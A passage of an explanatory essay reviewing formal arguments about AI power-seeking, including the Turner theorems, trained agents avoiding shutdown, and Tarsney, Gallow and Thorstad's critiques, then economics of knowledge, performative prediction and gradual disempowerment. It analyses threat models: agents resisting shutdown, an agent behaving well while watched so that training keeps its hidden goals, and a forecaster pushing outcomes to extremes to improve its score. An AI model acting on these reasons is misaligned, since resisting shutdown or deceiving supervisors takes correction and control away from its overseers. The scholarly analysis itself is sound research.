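V* is the highest total reward the agent can expect from state s under reward function R, and E averages over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't influence. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can stay where it is or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

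This definition assumes that the agent finds the best policy, which gives odd results for agents that can't. Anyone buying a lottery ticket would have the power to win, because some policy picks the winning number. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a second version based on the best policy the agent knows about. Under that version, an agent can gain power just by learning how its surroundings work, which is closer to what people mean when they worry about capability.

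There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" needs a definition too. Turner and colleagues compare each function with its own rearrangements. The utilities 10, 5, 3 and 0, for example, can be assigned to A, B, C and D in 24 ways. A gets the 10 in six of them, and an outcome behind the right door gets it in the other 18. Any four different numbers give the same ratio. A comparison holds for "most" reward functions if, in every such set of rearrangements, at least as many functions favour it as oppose it, so "most" can mean as little as an even split. This definition doesn't require anyone to estimate which numbers are likely, but it counts every rearrangement equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers may be more likely to specify some than others, and the factory that builds machines to pursue A is an extreme case.

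One theorem compares two actions. Suppose the futures available after the first action include a copy, with the states relabelled, of those available after the second. Then, under some further conditions, the first action gives the agent at least as much power and is at least as likely to be optimal, for most reward functions. Exact copies are rare in practice. Another theorem avoids this difficulty but applies only to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Such agents tend not to end up in any particular state for ever. Since models usually represent shutdown as a state with no exit, these agents tend to avoid it. Similarly, if arbitrary rewards replace the usual score in Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal to dodge the ghost, because dying leads to one final screen while surviving leads to thousands of other possibilities.

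Whether an agent tends to keep its options open depends heavily on how much it values future rewards. If the discount factor γ is 0, the agent cares only about the next state, so a door that leads to many later choices is no more likely to be the better one than a door that leads to a dead end.

Seeking power is not always optimal. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment in which one position has a power of 3/4 and another a power of 2/3, yet going to the more powerful position is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. Most goals are better served by going elsewhere. Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. They only conjecture that patient agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and they have no formal account of when one agent's power-seeking disempowers another.

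### From optimal agents to trained ones

Real systems are seldom optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A decision-making procedure may have adjustable settings, such as the utilities of A, B, C and D. It is retargetable if, whenever its settings lead it to the smaller set of outcomes, rearranging them would lead it to the larger set. If there are n ways of rearranging them that never produce the same settings twice, at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller one. For the two doors, n is 3, because a machine that assigns A the highest utility would go right if we swapped A's utility with that of B, C or D.

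The result covers any procedure whose choices depend on the expected utilities of outcomes, including one that always picks the worst. That procedure would also choose the right-hand door three times in four, since the worst outcome is usually behind it. The theorem is therefore more about flexibility than about rationality. It doesn't apply to a procedure that picks A whatever its settings, because such a procedure isn't retargetable.

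Capability matters because a system can only be steered towards outcomes it can reach. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to leave the first room to find most of the treasure. An older learning algorithm called DQN never leaves that room, so no choice of reward can make it seek something outside. An algorithm that explores better can learn to pursue many different things, most of them outside the first room. They speculate that more impressive training methods are generally more retargetable and will therefore tend to produce agents that seek power. If they are right, a weak system's good behaviour is poor evidence of how a strong one will behave, because the weak system may be unable to find a way to resist shutdown.

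One objection is that training shapes an agent's goals, so they should not be treated as random. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore consider only the goals that fit everything the agent did in training. Several goals may fit. In the game CoinRun, for example, agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far end could have learned to pursue either the coin or the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and ran to the end.

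Krakovna and Kramar then imagine a trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Training never reached the states that lie ahead, so any rewards for those states are compatible with it, and swapping them gives another compatible goal. If there are n states that the agent could keep returning to often enough, about n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. With nine such states, that is 90%.

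Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind the proof. The agent must be patient. No reward can be negative, since an agent that expected only losses might welcome shutdown. The agent must be equally likely to end up with any goal compatible with its training, and no state it can reach from the new situation can have appeared in training. The proof depends most on these last two assumptions, which together imply that training has no bearing on what the agent wants in new situations. Engineers who had taught a robot to leave its off-switch alone in a thousand buildings would expect at least some of that lesson to carry over to the next one. How much carries over is an empirical question, but the proof assumes that nothing does.

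### When options cannot be ranked

The philosopher Christian Tarsney models an agent that moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches an outcome. His proofs don't use Markov processes or rewards that add up over time. At each position in the tree, the agent has a set of lotteries it could bring about through its choices from then on. Its utility function is random, and Tarsney assumes only that swapping the utilities of two outcomes leaves a function equally likely, that no range of functions is excluded, and that the agent is not indifferent to everything.

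Suppose some measure of power ranks one position above another. Tarsney distinguishes three strengths of convergence:

- Weak: a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position.
- Strict: it is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position.
- Absolute: it chooses the higher-ranked position with probability 1.

How strongly agents converge on power depends on how "more power" is defined. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, the convergence is strict. If it extends the other's range of lotteries in every direction, the convergence is absolute, because the agent can always shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. More money or computing power might extend an agent's range in roughly this way. The results are weaker for positions that offer different things. If one position offers a relabelled copy of the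 other's lotteries and some extra ones, the convergence may be only weak, but it is strict if the position extends beyond that copy in every direction.

Survival more or less fits the first definition. An agent that stays on can usually do nothing, which leads to whatever would have happened without it, and it can also do other things. Free information fits too, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. For such choices, Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible positions can predict, even weakly, what random agents will choose.

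His proof works for any number of outcomes from three upwards. Suppose there are four. In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome and then faces an equal chance of each of the other three. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. The best expected utility available to two kinds of agent is:

| | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
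|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that likes nearly every outcome wants protection from the few it dislikes, while an agent that likes hardly any wants a better chance of getting one it likes. Neither option gives more power in a sense that would predict which one an agent chooses, unless we know which kind of agent is more common. That is information about goals, even though it doesn't favour any particular outcome.

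The difficulty disappears when power is absolute. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, including the one it most wanted, so no other position would be better for any goal. Near-absolute power is nearly as good, because small changes in what an agent can do make only small differences to its expected utility.

An agent that would benefit from power might still not try to get it. Suppose that the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0, and that a bid for total control would bring the best outcome if it succeeded and the worst if it failed. An agent that could expect 0.2 by leaving things alone should make the bid if its chance of success is above 20%, while one that could expect 0.9 should wait for a chance above 90%. It is therefore easiest to predict what agents will do when they have a good chance of near-absolute power and poor prospects without it.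 Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence may have relatively little predictive value in a world of many rivals, where nobody can hope for total control and pursuing power is risky.

### Biases without guarantees

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are drawn at random, and asks how much follows from that. Something can be useful to such an agent without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become billionaires, because they would rather spend the time on something else and would probably fail.

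Gallow first considers one-off decisions. Suppose that Sia's utility for each way the world could turn out is an independent draw from a distribution that is symmetric around the same average. For any two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one. In the example of the two doors, the machine went right three times in four because it could choose between B, C and D after going through the right door. If a die had decided which of the three it received, the right door would have been worth the average of their utilities, which is as likely to be below A's utility as above it.

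Gallow finds three biases in more complicated decisions. First, when there are three or more acts, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves little to chance. The utility of an unpredictable act is an average over many outcomes, so it tends to be middling, which makes the act less likely to be the best of several. The effect can be small. In one example with three acts, the most likely choice has a probability of about 38% and the least likely about 29%.

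Second, Sia is often more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between a and b, or adopt new ones that will make her choose a. Keeping them gives her two results to pick from, while changing them gives her only one. If the utilities of all three results are drawn at random in the same way, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3, even if she also cares about the change for its own sake.

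The third bias is towards choices that lead to more choices. If Sia is offered one prize a day for many days and can take only one, she is very likely to pass up the first, because it would have to beat all the later ones.

Gallow finds general support for only one of the goals on Bostrom's list, preserving one's desires. Better technology and better thinking might well leave more to chance, since an agent cannot easily foresee what it will do once it is cleverer. The bias towards more choices does not even imply that an agent will try to survive. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, where she has a one-in-six chance of dying and faces the same choice again if she lives. She is more likely to play, because playing leads to further choices. The example is contrived, and an agent would usually have more choices if it avoided a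 risk of death.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes goal preservation, the one item that Gallow keeps. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal is not failing to pursue a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. The natural reply is Häggström's point that an agent judges any new goal by the one it still has. This reply seems right for an agent that plans ahead and judges plans by their outcomes, but it has less force for an agent whose goals drift without any decision to change them.

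Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to name a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500 million than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. Similarly, a bias towards acts that harm humanity, if there were one, could still leave those acts unlikely.

Tarsney has a good reply, which is that a given probability matters more when the stakes are higher. A 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. One of Gallow's own results shows how such figures can arise. If Sia's desires are random, each act in a one-off choice between three has a probability of at least 1/4. That would be alarming if one of the acts were seizing control of a country. But this minimum comes from our ignorance of Sia's desires, not from the usefulness of power, so it applies equally to the other two acts. It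 also shrinks quickly as options are added, to about one in 500,000 with 20 acts.

*The Veto Variable* tries to avoid assuming how goals are distributed. It argues that almost any settled goal is harder to achieve if people can revoke it, but concedes that showing the direction of an incentive without its size is not enough to make a prediction.

### From useful to catastrophic

David Thorstad, another philosopher, asks how one gets from results like these to the fear that AI will take over. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he separates three claims that writers often run together:

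1. Power would help a wide range of agents to achieve their goals.
2. A wide range of agents would probably seek power.
3. They would probably seek so much that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently and catastrophically disempowered.

The first claim is fairly well supported. Tarsney's results support it for idealised agents, and Gallow grants that it is nearly true by definition if "power" means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up. If power means having more options, there are exceptions, since more options take longer to consider and having more than others may cause resentment. Sharadin raises a more basic difficulty in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. The claim that power promotes a goal depends on an account of what promoting a goal is, and Sharadin argues that the existing accounts do not support the frightening conclusions.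 For most practical purposes, though, it is enough that an agent with more money, information or computing power could usually do more of what it wanted.

Thorstad objects to the second step on the grounds that agents have more than one goal. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A defender can answer that this assumes the agent has such scruples, when an agent with random values would be as likely to enjoy breaking the law as to dislike it. Tarsney similarly argues that if we know nothing about an agent's values, it is no more likely to dislike power for its own sake than to like it.

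But developers do know something about the values they are trying to instil. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that such systems can understand what people mean by a crudely worded goal. It is weaker evidence about what a system with real power would do, since an agent can understand a moral rule without caring about it.

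*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective (2022)* gives another reason to doubt that training would remove the tendency. An agent with unwanted, far-reaching goals could behave well as long as it expected supervisors to penalise anything else. Training would then reward its good behaviour and reinforce the unwanted goals behind it. This may be the best reply to Thorstad's second objection, because it explains how training could preserve a desire for power that developers were trying to remove. The argument assumes that the agent already has such goals and can tell when people are watching. The second claim is therefore plausible for an agent with one dominant goal and little to lose, but undecided for an agent with many goals that limit one another.

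The third step is harder still. Nearly every system will be misaligned to some degree, but an agent that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be harmless. Thorstad argues that to cause a catastrophe, an agent would have to care much too little about disempowering people, or want something else so much that it outweighed the harm. The known cases in which training instilled the wrong goal are far less severe. In one, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys went on collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad adds that many of these cases involve very simple systems.

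A defender has two replies. The first is Tarsney's point that an agent that could easily get near-absolute power would have reason to take it under almost any goal that the existing world did not already satisfy. The second is that the third claim is stronger than it needs to be to justify the fear. If a single agent could disempower humanity, it would not matter much whether a wide range of others would have held back. The second reply is fair, but it shifts the argument from most possible goals to the goals of the few most capable systems, which we cannot infer from a theorem about random goals.

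Thorstad also objects specifically to the theorem of Turner and colleagues. He argues that it bears on the wrong part of the argument. An agent's resistance to shutdown helps explain why people might be unable to stop it if it were already trying to take over, but not why it would try. One possible reason is that controlling the people who might order a shutdown is the surest way to avoid one. But an agent might also avoid shutdown by being useful, and the theorem does not compare the two methods.

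One of his objections is a thought experiment called Dreamland. Developers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. It can move freely around the network but never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. The example of the two doors shows why. If we divide A into six versions and let the machine choose between them, there are nine outcomes and only three are behind the right door, so the probability of going right drops from 3/4 to 1/3.

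If agents would go to Dreamland, the danger is easy to remove. If they wouldn't, it is presumably because all ways of counting sheep are much the same to them. The second answer is more sensible, but it means that counting states is not enough, because it also matters which differences between them the agent cares about. The world outside probably does offer far more variety than any network a developer could build, as a defender might add, but this too is a claim about which differences matter to the agent, and the theorem does not establish it.

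Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, and the ways those values could be rearranged do not affect what it does. Suppose a man assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he narrowly escaped becoming one. If he could also blackmail or murder her, many more rearrangements would make him a criminal, yet he would be no more dangerous. Krakovna and Kramar offer the best reply, because they rearrange only the values that training left open. Counting these rearrangements can be relevant to a trained agent, provided that training does leave those values open and favours none of the possibilities.

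### Which reading the theorems support

This work does not support the claim that every goal gives an agent reason to seek power. Gallow proves that for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. For example, an agent that only wanted to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by stopping to gather resources.

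The theorems support a modest version of the most-goals reading. If goals are spread evenly over outcomes, and the agent is patient and will be able to choose again later, it will more often than not keep its options open, which will often mean avoiding shutdown. But an agent need not reshape the world to keep its options open. A machine could do so by sitting in a warehouse with its batteries charged. The proofs don't measure how large an agent's effects would be, except in the limiting case where it can control almost everything.

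The theorems give less support to the same-change reading. Of the machines with random goals that go through the right door, a third go on to B, a third to C and a third to D, so the same first move leads to three different worlds. As for the response reading, these models have a single agent in surroundings that follow fixed rules. People can appear only as part of those surroundings, without goals of their own or institutions that adapt to the agent.

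For the same reason, an agent's power does not by itself imply a loss of power for society. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept whatever toppings another suggests. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way. This is fairly likely between people and a machine with alien goals, but the theorems do not establish it.

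The theorems can also suggest that an agent would leave nature intact. Turner and colleagues note that a robot crossing a room with a vase in it will tend not to break the vase immediately, because a broken vase leaves fewer options than a whole one. Likewise, no one can restore an ancient forest once it is cleared, so an agent keeping its options open would have some reason to leave it standing, at least until it had a use for the wood or the land. Whether clearing the forest would open more options than it closed depends on what the agent could build there and how much energy and material it needed.

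## Theory of information and prediction

The agents in those theorems mostly know how their world works. A real system would have to learn this, partly by studying people who react to being studied. Economists have argued for about a century over how much a single mind could know about a society, a debate that began with disagreements about socialism.

### Knowledge scattered among many people

Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that planners could not work out whether steel was worth more in railways or in hospitals, because steel has no meaningful price unless people buy and sell it. Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices by trial and error, changing them whenever goods ran short or piled up. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, answered that the main difficulty was gathering the relevant facts rather than calculating with them. If one mind had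 them all, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of logic, but they are scattered among millions of people. One person knows that a machine is idle, and another that a ship is about to sail half empty. Statistics leave such facts out, because whoever compiles them must group items that differ in place and quality. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

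That man also needs to know what is happening elsewhere, and Hayek thought the man could learn most of this from prices. Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin. The price rises, and manufacturers use less tin or switch to substitutes, which then become more expensive too. Hardly any of them know why the price rose, and they don't need to. Hayek thought no single mind could ever have all this information, though one that did might conceivably have reached the same result.

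Some of the scattered knowledge is also tacit, meaning that the people who have it can't put it into words. The Cosmos Institute essay *AI won’t fix central planning* gives the example of a bank manager who senses in a meeting that something is wrong with a borrower. She is responding to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he behaved last time, but she could not list these cues if her head office asked.

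### When knowledge can travel

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens Hayek's case because it can turn tacit local knowledge into data that a head office can copy, and because it lets the head office process far more data than any group of people could.

They model a business such as a chain of cafés. A manager can put effort into learning what her neighbourhood likes, and she will put in more if she owns the ovens, because she could then earn something from that knowledge even if she fell out with the chain. If nobody else can acquire her knowledge, the ovens are useless without her, and the business as a whole does better when she owns them. If headquarters can acquire it, the benefits of coordinating the cafés may outweigh her loss of motivation. Central ownership is certain to be better when

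λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here N is the number of cafés and K is the number headquarters can keep track of. Coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort by λ, and α is the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that she could get without headquarters. With 21 cafés and an α of 0.2, λ must be above 3.66 if headquarters can keep track of only seven cafés. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 21, λ only has to be above 1.22.

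Some firms centralized local decisions before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to decide when each shop should mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite from 1987, and its central managers came to decide what each one stocked. These cases are good evidence that a firm can move decisions away from the people on the spot, but weaker evidence that anyone could plan an economy, because both firms still relied on market prices for what they bought, and their customers could shop elsewhere.

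AI could also move decisions away from the centre. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that a franchise's headquarters also has tacit knowledge, for instance about marketing and supply chains. With AI, a restaurant could forecast demand and manage its stock as well as a large chain does, so it might not need to belong to one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outwards, but expect the centre to keep its advantage where activities depend heavily on one another. Much depends on who has access to the best systems. Goldfarb expects AI to spread as quickly as personal computers and the internet did, which is less likely if the strongest models stay inside the companies that build them.

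Both sides expect AI to change who makes decisions, and neither argument depends on what the AI values. This supports the response reading, though the two sides don't agree on the direction of the change.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

A planner's data may be poor because people have reasons to hide what they know. If a café manager expects headquarters to raise her target after a good month, she may hold back some sales until the next month. Cameras and electronic tills make this harder. But once she knows which figures the system uses, she can improve them by neglecting things it doesn't measure.

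More data would not help with knowledge that doesn't exist yet. When Sony launched the Walkman in 1979, its own market research had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. Cosmos Institute argues that no survey could have found that demand, because the Walkman helped create it. In *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, Martinelli (2024) uses this idea to argue that central planning is impossible in principle. He distinguishes reactive agents, which find ways to reach a given goal, from proactive ones, which set new goals. Markets depend on entrepreneurs, who are proactive, and he holds that no planning body could replace them, however good its AI.

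This objection is strong against a planner that only collects data, but much weaker against a system that can act, because that system could launch a thousand products and see which ones sold. Even if someone else set its overall aim of making money, it would still be doing most of what Martinelli's entrepreneurs do. It would also be changing people's tastes to learn about them, much as a system might have to change policies to get the data that Dominitz and Manski found missing.

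Other people's AI would also make the planner's task harder. Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* (2025) predicts an economy of millions of AI agents that buy, sell and strategise. Any system trying to organise that economy would have to predict what those agents will do, so planning would get harder as the computing power available for it grew. The argument explicitly assumes that no AI will be far ahead of the rest, so it applies to a world of many similar systems but only weakly to a singleton.

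Simulations have not settled the dispute. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares central and dispersed planning, but does not yet test both on the same discovery problem, and discovery is where Hayek's followers think markets have the advantage.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A planner with all this knowledge would face another difficulty once it shared its conclusions, because people might act on its predictions and so change the outcomes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions that influence outcomes in this way performative.

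Suppose 1,000 drivers would use a road if they expected no delay, and 20 of them stay away for each minute of delay in the forecast. Each driver on the road adds 0.05 minutes to the actual delay. If the forecast is f minutes, then

actual delay = 0.05 × (1,000 − 20f) = 50 − f

A forecast of a 50-minute delay empties the road, so there is no delay. A forecast of no delay fills it, which causes a 50-minute delay. Only a forecast of 25 minutes comes true, because it brings out 500 drivers, who cause a 25-minute delay.

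A forecaster who knew the formula could solve it for f. One who didn't might simply publish yesterday's delay as today's forecast, which is a basic form of retraining. Whether this works depends on how strongly drivers react:

| Drivers who stay away per forecast minute | Forecast that comes true | Successive forecasts, starting at 22 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33.3 | 22, 39, 30.5, 34.8, 32.6 |
| 20 | 25 | 22, 28, 22, 28, 22 |
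| 30 | 20 | 22, 17, 24.5, 13.3, 30.1 |

In the first case, the forecasts settle. In the second, they swing back and forth forever, and in the third, the swings grow until the road is alternately empty and full.

The general theory replaces the forecast with a model θ, such as the settings of a neural network. D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when people use that model, and ℓ measures the model's error on a piece of data Z. In the notation of *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024), the model's performative risk is its average error in the world it helps to create:

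Risk(θ, D(θ)) = E<sub>Z∼D(θ)</sub>[ℓ(Z; θ)]

A model is performatively stable if, on the data that results from its deployment, no other model would do better. Retraining on that data then leaves the model unchanged.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable point if ε < γ/β, where ε is how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit, γ is a lower limit on how sharply the error curves as the model changes, and β is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the error changes with the model or the data. With squared error, γ and β are both 2, so retraining converges if each extra minute of forecast delay changes the actual delay by less than a minute. In the three rows of the table, each extra minute changes the actual delay by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 minutes.

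Cautious retraining can help. If the forecaster in the second row published the midpoint between yesterday's forecast and yesterday's delay, the next forecast would be exactly 25. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes more general methods that prevent large jumps between successive models. But the problem may be harder for a better forecaster, because drivers are likely to react more strongly to forecasts they trust.

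### Choosing which forecast comes true

When a forecast affects the outcome, more than one forecast can be accurate. Suppose a bank has 1,000 equal depositors and can repay 400 of them at short notice, and 100 need their money this week. If a trusted system forecasts that the bank will survive, only those 100 withdraw, and it survives. If the system forecasts that the bank will fail, all 1,000 rush to withdraw, and it fails. Either forecast would come true, so accuracy can't determine which one to publish. A system that cared about the depositors would publish the first, while one that had bet against the bank would prefer the second. Publishing nothing would leave the outcome to rumour.

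Two equally capable and accurate AI systems could have opposite effects if their values differed. Both effects would be large, but the difference between them counts against the view that highly capable AI would cause the same changes whatever its values.

Retraining can also settle on a bad forecast. Suppose a review site forecasts each new restaurant's chance of surviving its first year, and diners and lenders act on the forecast, so that the real chance is 20% plus 0.6 times the forecast. If the site starts at 0% and retrains repeatedly, its forecasts rise to 20%, 32% and 39% and approach 50%, where the forecast equals the real chance. If each forecast is scored by its squared distance from the outcome (1 for survival, 0 for closure), a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, the worst average score of any forecast the site could make. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a similar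 example, in which retraining converges to the point with the highest performative risk.

The site would get a better average score, 0.2, by forecasting either 0% or 100%. 80% of the restaurants close under the first forecast, and 20% close under the second. A system that valued only its score, and understood its own influence, would have a reason to push restaurants towards one extreme or the other, because that makes them easier to predict. It would have no reason to prefer the forecast that keeps most of them open.

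### Bargaining with someone who knows more

A system can also profit from information without publishing it. Suppose a shop buys bicycles for $60 each. Half its customers would pay up to $100 and the other half up to $70, but the shop can't tell them apart. Charging everyone $100 brings an average profit of $20 per customer, compared with $10 at a price of $70. So the shop charges $100, and half the customers leave without a bicycle.

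If a pricing algorithm could predict exactly what each customer would pay for a bicycle, the shop could charge some $100 and others $70. Every customer would then get a bicycle, and the shop's average profit would rise to $25. But the customers would gain almost nothing, because each would pay as much as the bicycle was worth to them. The shop would have the same reason to do this whether its profits funded a hospital or its owner's gambling. Customers could protect themselves by going to a rival shop or using their own AI system to bargain.

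Unequal information can drive people away from financial markets. Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published a classic model of this in 1985. Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either $0 or $100, with equal probability. One trader in ten knows which, and the others buy or sell at random. When someone wants to buy from a dealer, the dealer has to allow for the chance that this person knows the share is worth $100. The probability that it is worth $100 is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. To break even, the dealer must sell at $55 and, by the same reasoning, buy at $45. If half the traders were informed, the prices would be $75 and $25.

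The uninformed traders lose an average of $5 per trade in the first case and $25 in the second. Some of them will stop trading, which raises the share of informed traders and pushes the two prices further apart. George Akerlof had shown in 1970, with the example of used cars, that unequal information can close down a market altogether.

In the Glosten–Milgrom model, the informed traders gradually lose their advantage. Each purchase raises the dealer's estimate of the share's value, so the price moves towards the true value and everyone can learn from it. Brunnermeier (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* that AI could disrupt this process. To learn from a price, people need some idea of how other traders turn information into orders, which they may lack if those traders are AI systems that don't reason in human concepts. The AI systems have learned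 from a vast amount of human writing and may understand people quite well. Brunnermeier expects that weaker traders would then withdraw or move to markets that exclude AI.

He offers this as an extreme scenario to prepare for, and thinks AI's benefits to finance probably outweigh such risks. People would also have a partial remedy, because a dealer who can't follow an AI system's reasoning can still record what usually happens to a price after the system buys. If he is right about the scenario, though, AI systems that collect the scattered knowledge Hayek described could make prices less useful for sharing it.

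### Unequal computing power

Two traders with the same information may differ in how much they can do with it. Li and Deng (2025) study this in *Will AI Trade?* using simple two-player games. Each player commits in advance to an endless sequence of moves that eventually repeats, and more computing power means a longer repeating pattern. Their main example is matching pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails. One player wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they don't.

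Li and Deng's main theorem concerns two players who repeat patterns of moves, where the patterns grow without limit and the difference between their lengths becomes negligible compared with the lengths. In every finite two-player game, such players can get as close as they like to an equilibrium, where neither would gain by changing strategy, if and only if their patterns always differ in length from some point on. If one pattern has two moves and the other three, every move in the first meets every move in the second once in six rounds, so neither player can exploit the timing. If the patterns have the same length, each move in one always meets the same move in the other. In matching pennies, at least one player then wins at most half the rounds and could have won them all by choosing the right reply to each move.

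The paper's title suggests a broader result than the paper proves. Li and Deng use "trade" to mean a failure to reach equilibrium, and their model contains no goods or prices. The theorem covers only players who have nearly equal computing power and cannot react to each other's moves, so it does not apply to bargaining between a superintelligence and a person.

In part of another proof in the paper, players may use shorter patterns than their computing power allows. A stronger player that knows a weaker one's pattern can then switch to a pattern of the same length and choose the winning reply to every move, so it wins every round. Outside the model, the weaker player can defend itself by tossing the coin. Nobody can predict a fair toss, so the player wins half the rounds on average, however capable its opponent is. But people can rarely protect themselves this way in ordinary dealings, because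 someone who needs a loan can't decide at random whether to accept the terms.

### Limits on prediction and control

Genewein and colleagues list limits that would apply even to a superintelligence. No signal travels faster than light, and computing takes energy. Experiments on living things or whole economies run in real time unless someone can simulate them precisely enough. Building things takes time and materials, and measurements are never exact. Some problems would take any computer too long to solve perfectly, though approximate answers are often good enough. Other calculations, like AIXI's, are impossible for any computer. The list does not settle whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate.

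The limit on signals also affects who makes decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that a rover on Mars has to act on its own because messages from Earth take minutes to arrive. Even in an economy run entirely by AI, local systems would make some decisions.

Inexact measurements matter most in chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measuring the atmosphere twice as precisely would extend the useful forecast by two days, and measuring it a thousand times as precisely would extend it by about 20. More computing power would not help once measurement error was what limited the forecast. Averages can still be predictable. People can safely expect July in London to be warmer than January without knowing whether it will rain on July 14th.

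The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks societies are harder to predict than systems that merely have many variables. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, he argues that AI cannot predict even a coin toss and is even less likely to predict systems whose parts influence one another. He draws on a 1964 essay in which Hayek went beyond his earlier argument about planning.

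Some social events are fairly predictable, however, and AI has become good at predicting them. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test of predictions about future events. It uses a version of the squared-error score from the restaurant example, so lower is better and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. In October 2025, the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, and 0.101 for the best AI model. Based on the rate at which models were improving, the institute expected them to match superforecasters in late 2026, give or take about a year.

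An AI that matched superforecasters would be valuable, but superforecasters are often wrong. We also learn little from this comparison about how accurate an AI's forecasts would be when many people act on them, or how well it could predict the effects of reorganising a society, which might take decades to appear.

A system that can't predict something may still be able to control it. Nobody can reliably predict an ordinary coin toss, but a precise enough machine can make the coin land heads every time. A farmer who can't forecast the rain can build a reservoir. Similarly, a system whose plans depended on a river might dam or straighten it, because a regulated river is easier to plan around than a wild one. Systems with many different goals therefore have a reason to simplify surroundings they can't predict. Other reasons could outweigh this one. For example, a system that valued wild rivers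 for their own sake might prefer to live with the floods.

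## Arguments about institutions and human influence

Society could change a great deal even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. A small example is the use of software to decide where to send police patrols. When more officers patrol a district, they record more crime there, and the software then recommends more patrols. Großmann cites 2018 work by Ensign and colleagues showing that this loop can keep reinforcing itself even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go. One district then ends up with far more police than its crime rate justifies, even though the software and the officers are both doing their jobs.

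Großmann argues more generally that alignment does not carry over from the parts of a system to the whole. For example, town planners can read every objection to a new road because each one takes an evening to write. If AI lets each resident file a hundred, the planners can no longer cope, even though each AI system has done only what its user wanted. In an experiment he describes, Shen and colleagues built organisations of AI agents from models trained to follow a set of ethical principles. The organisations met business goals better than single agents did but followed the principles less well. The experiment supports Großmann's point but does not prove it because, as he acknowledges, it does not establish that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

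### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this worry to whole societies. They observe that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, though not perfectly or automatically. People steer these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Less visibly, institutions also serve people because they cannot run without human labour and thought.

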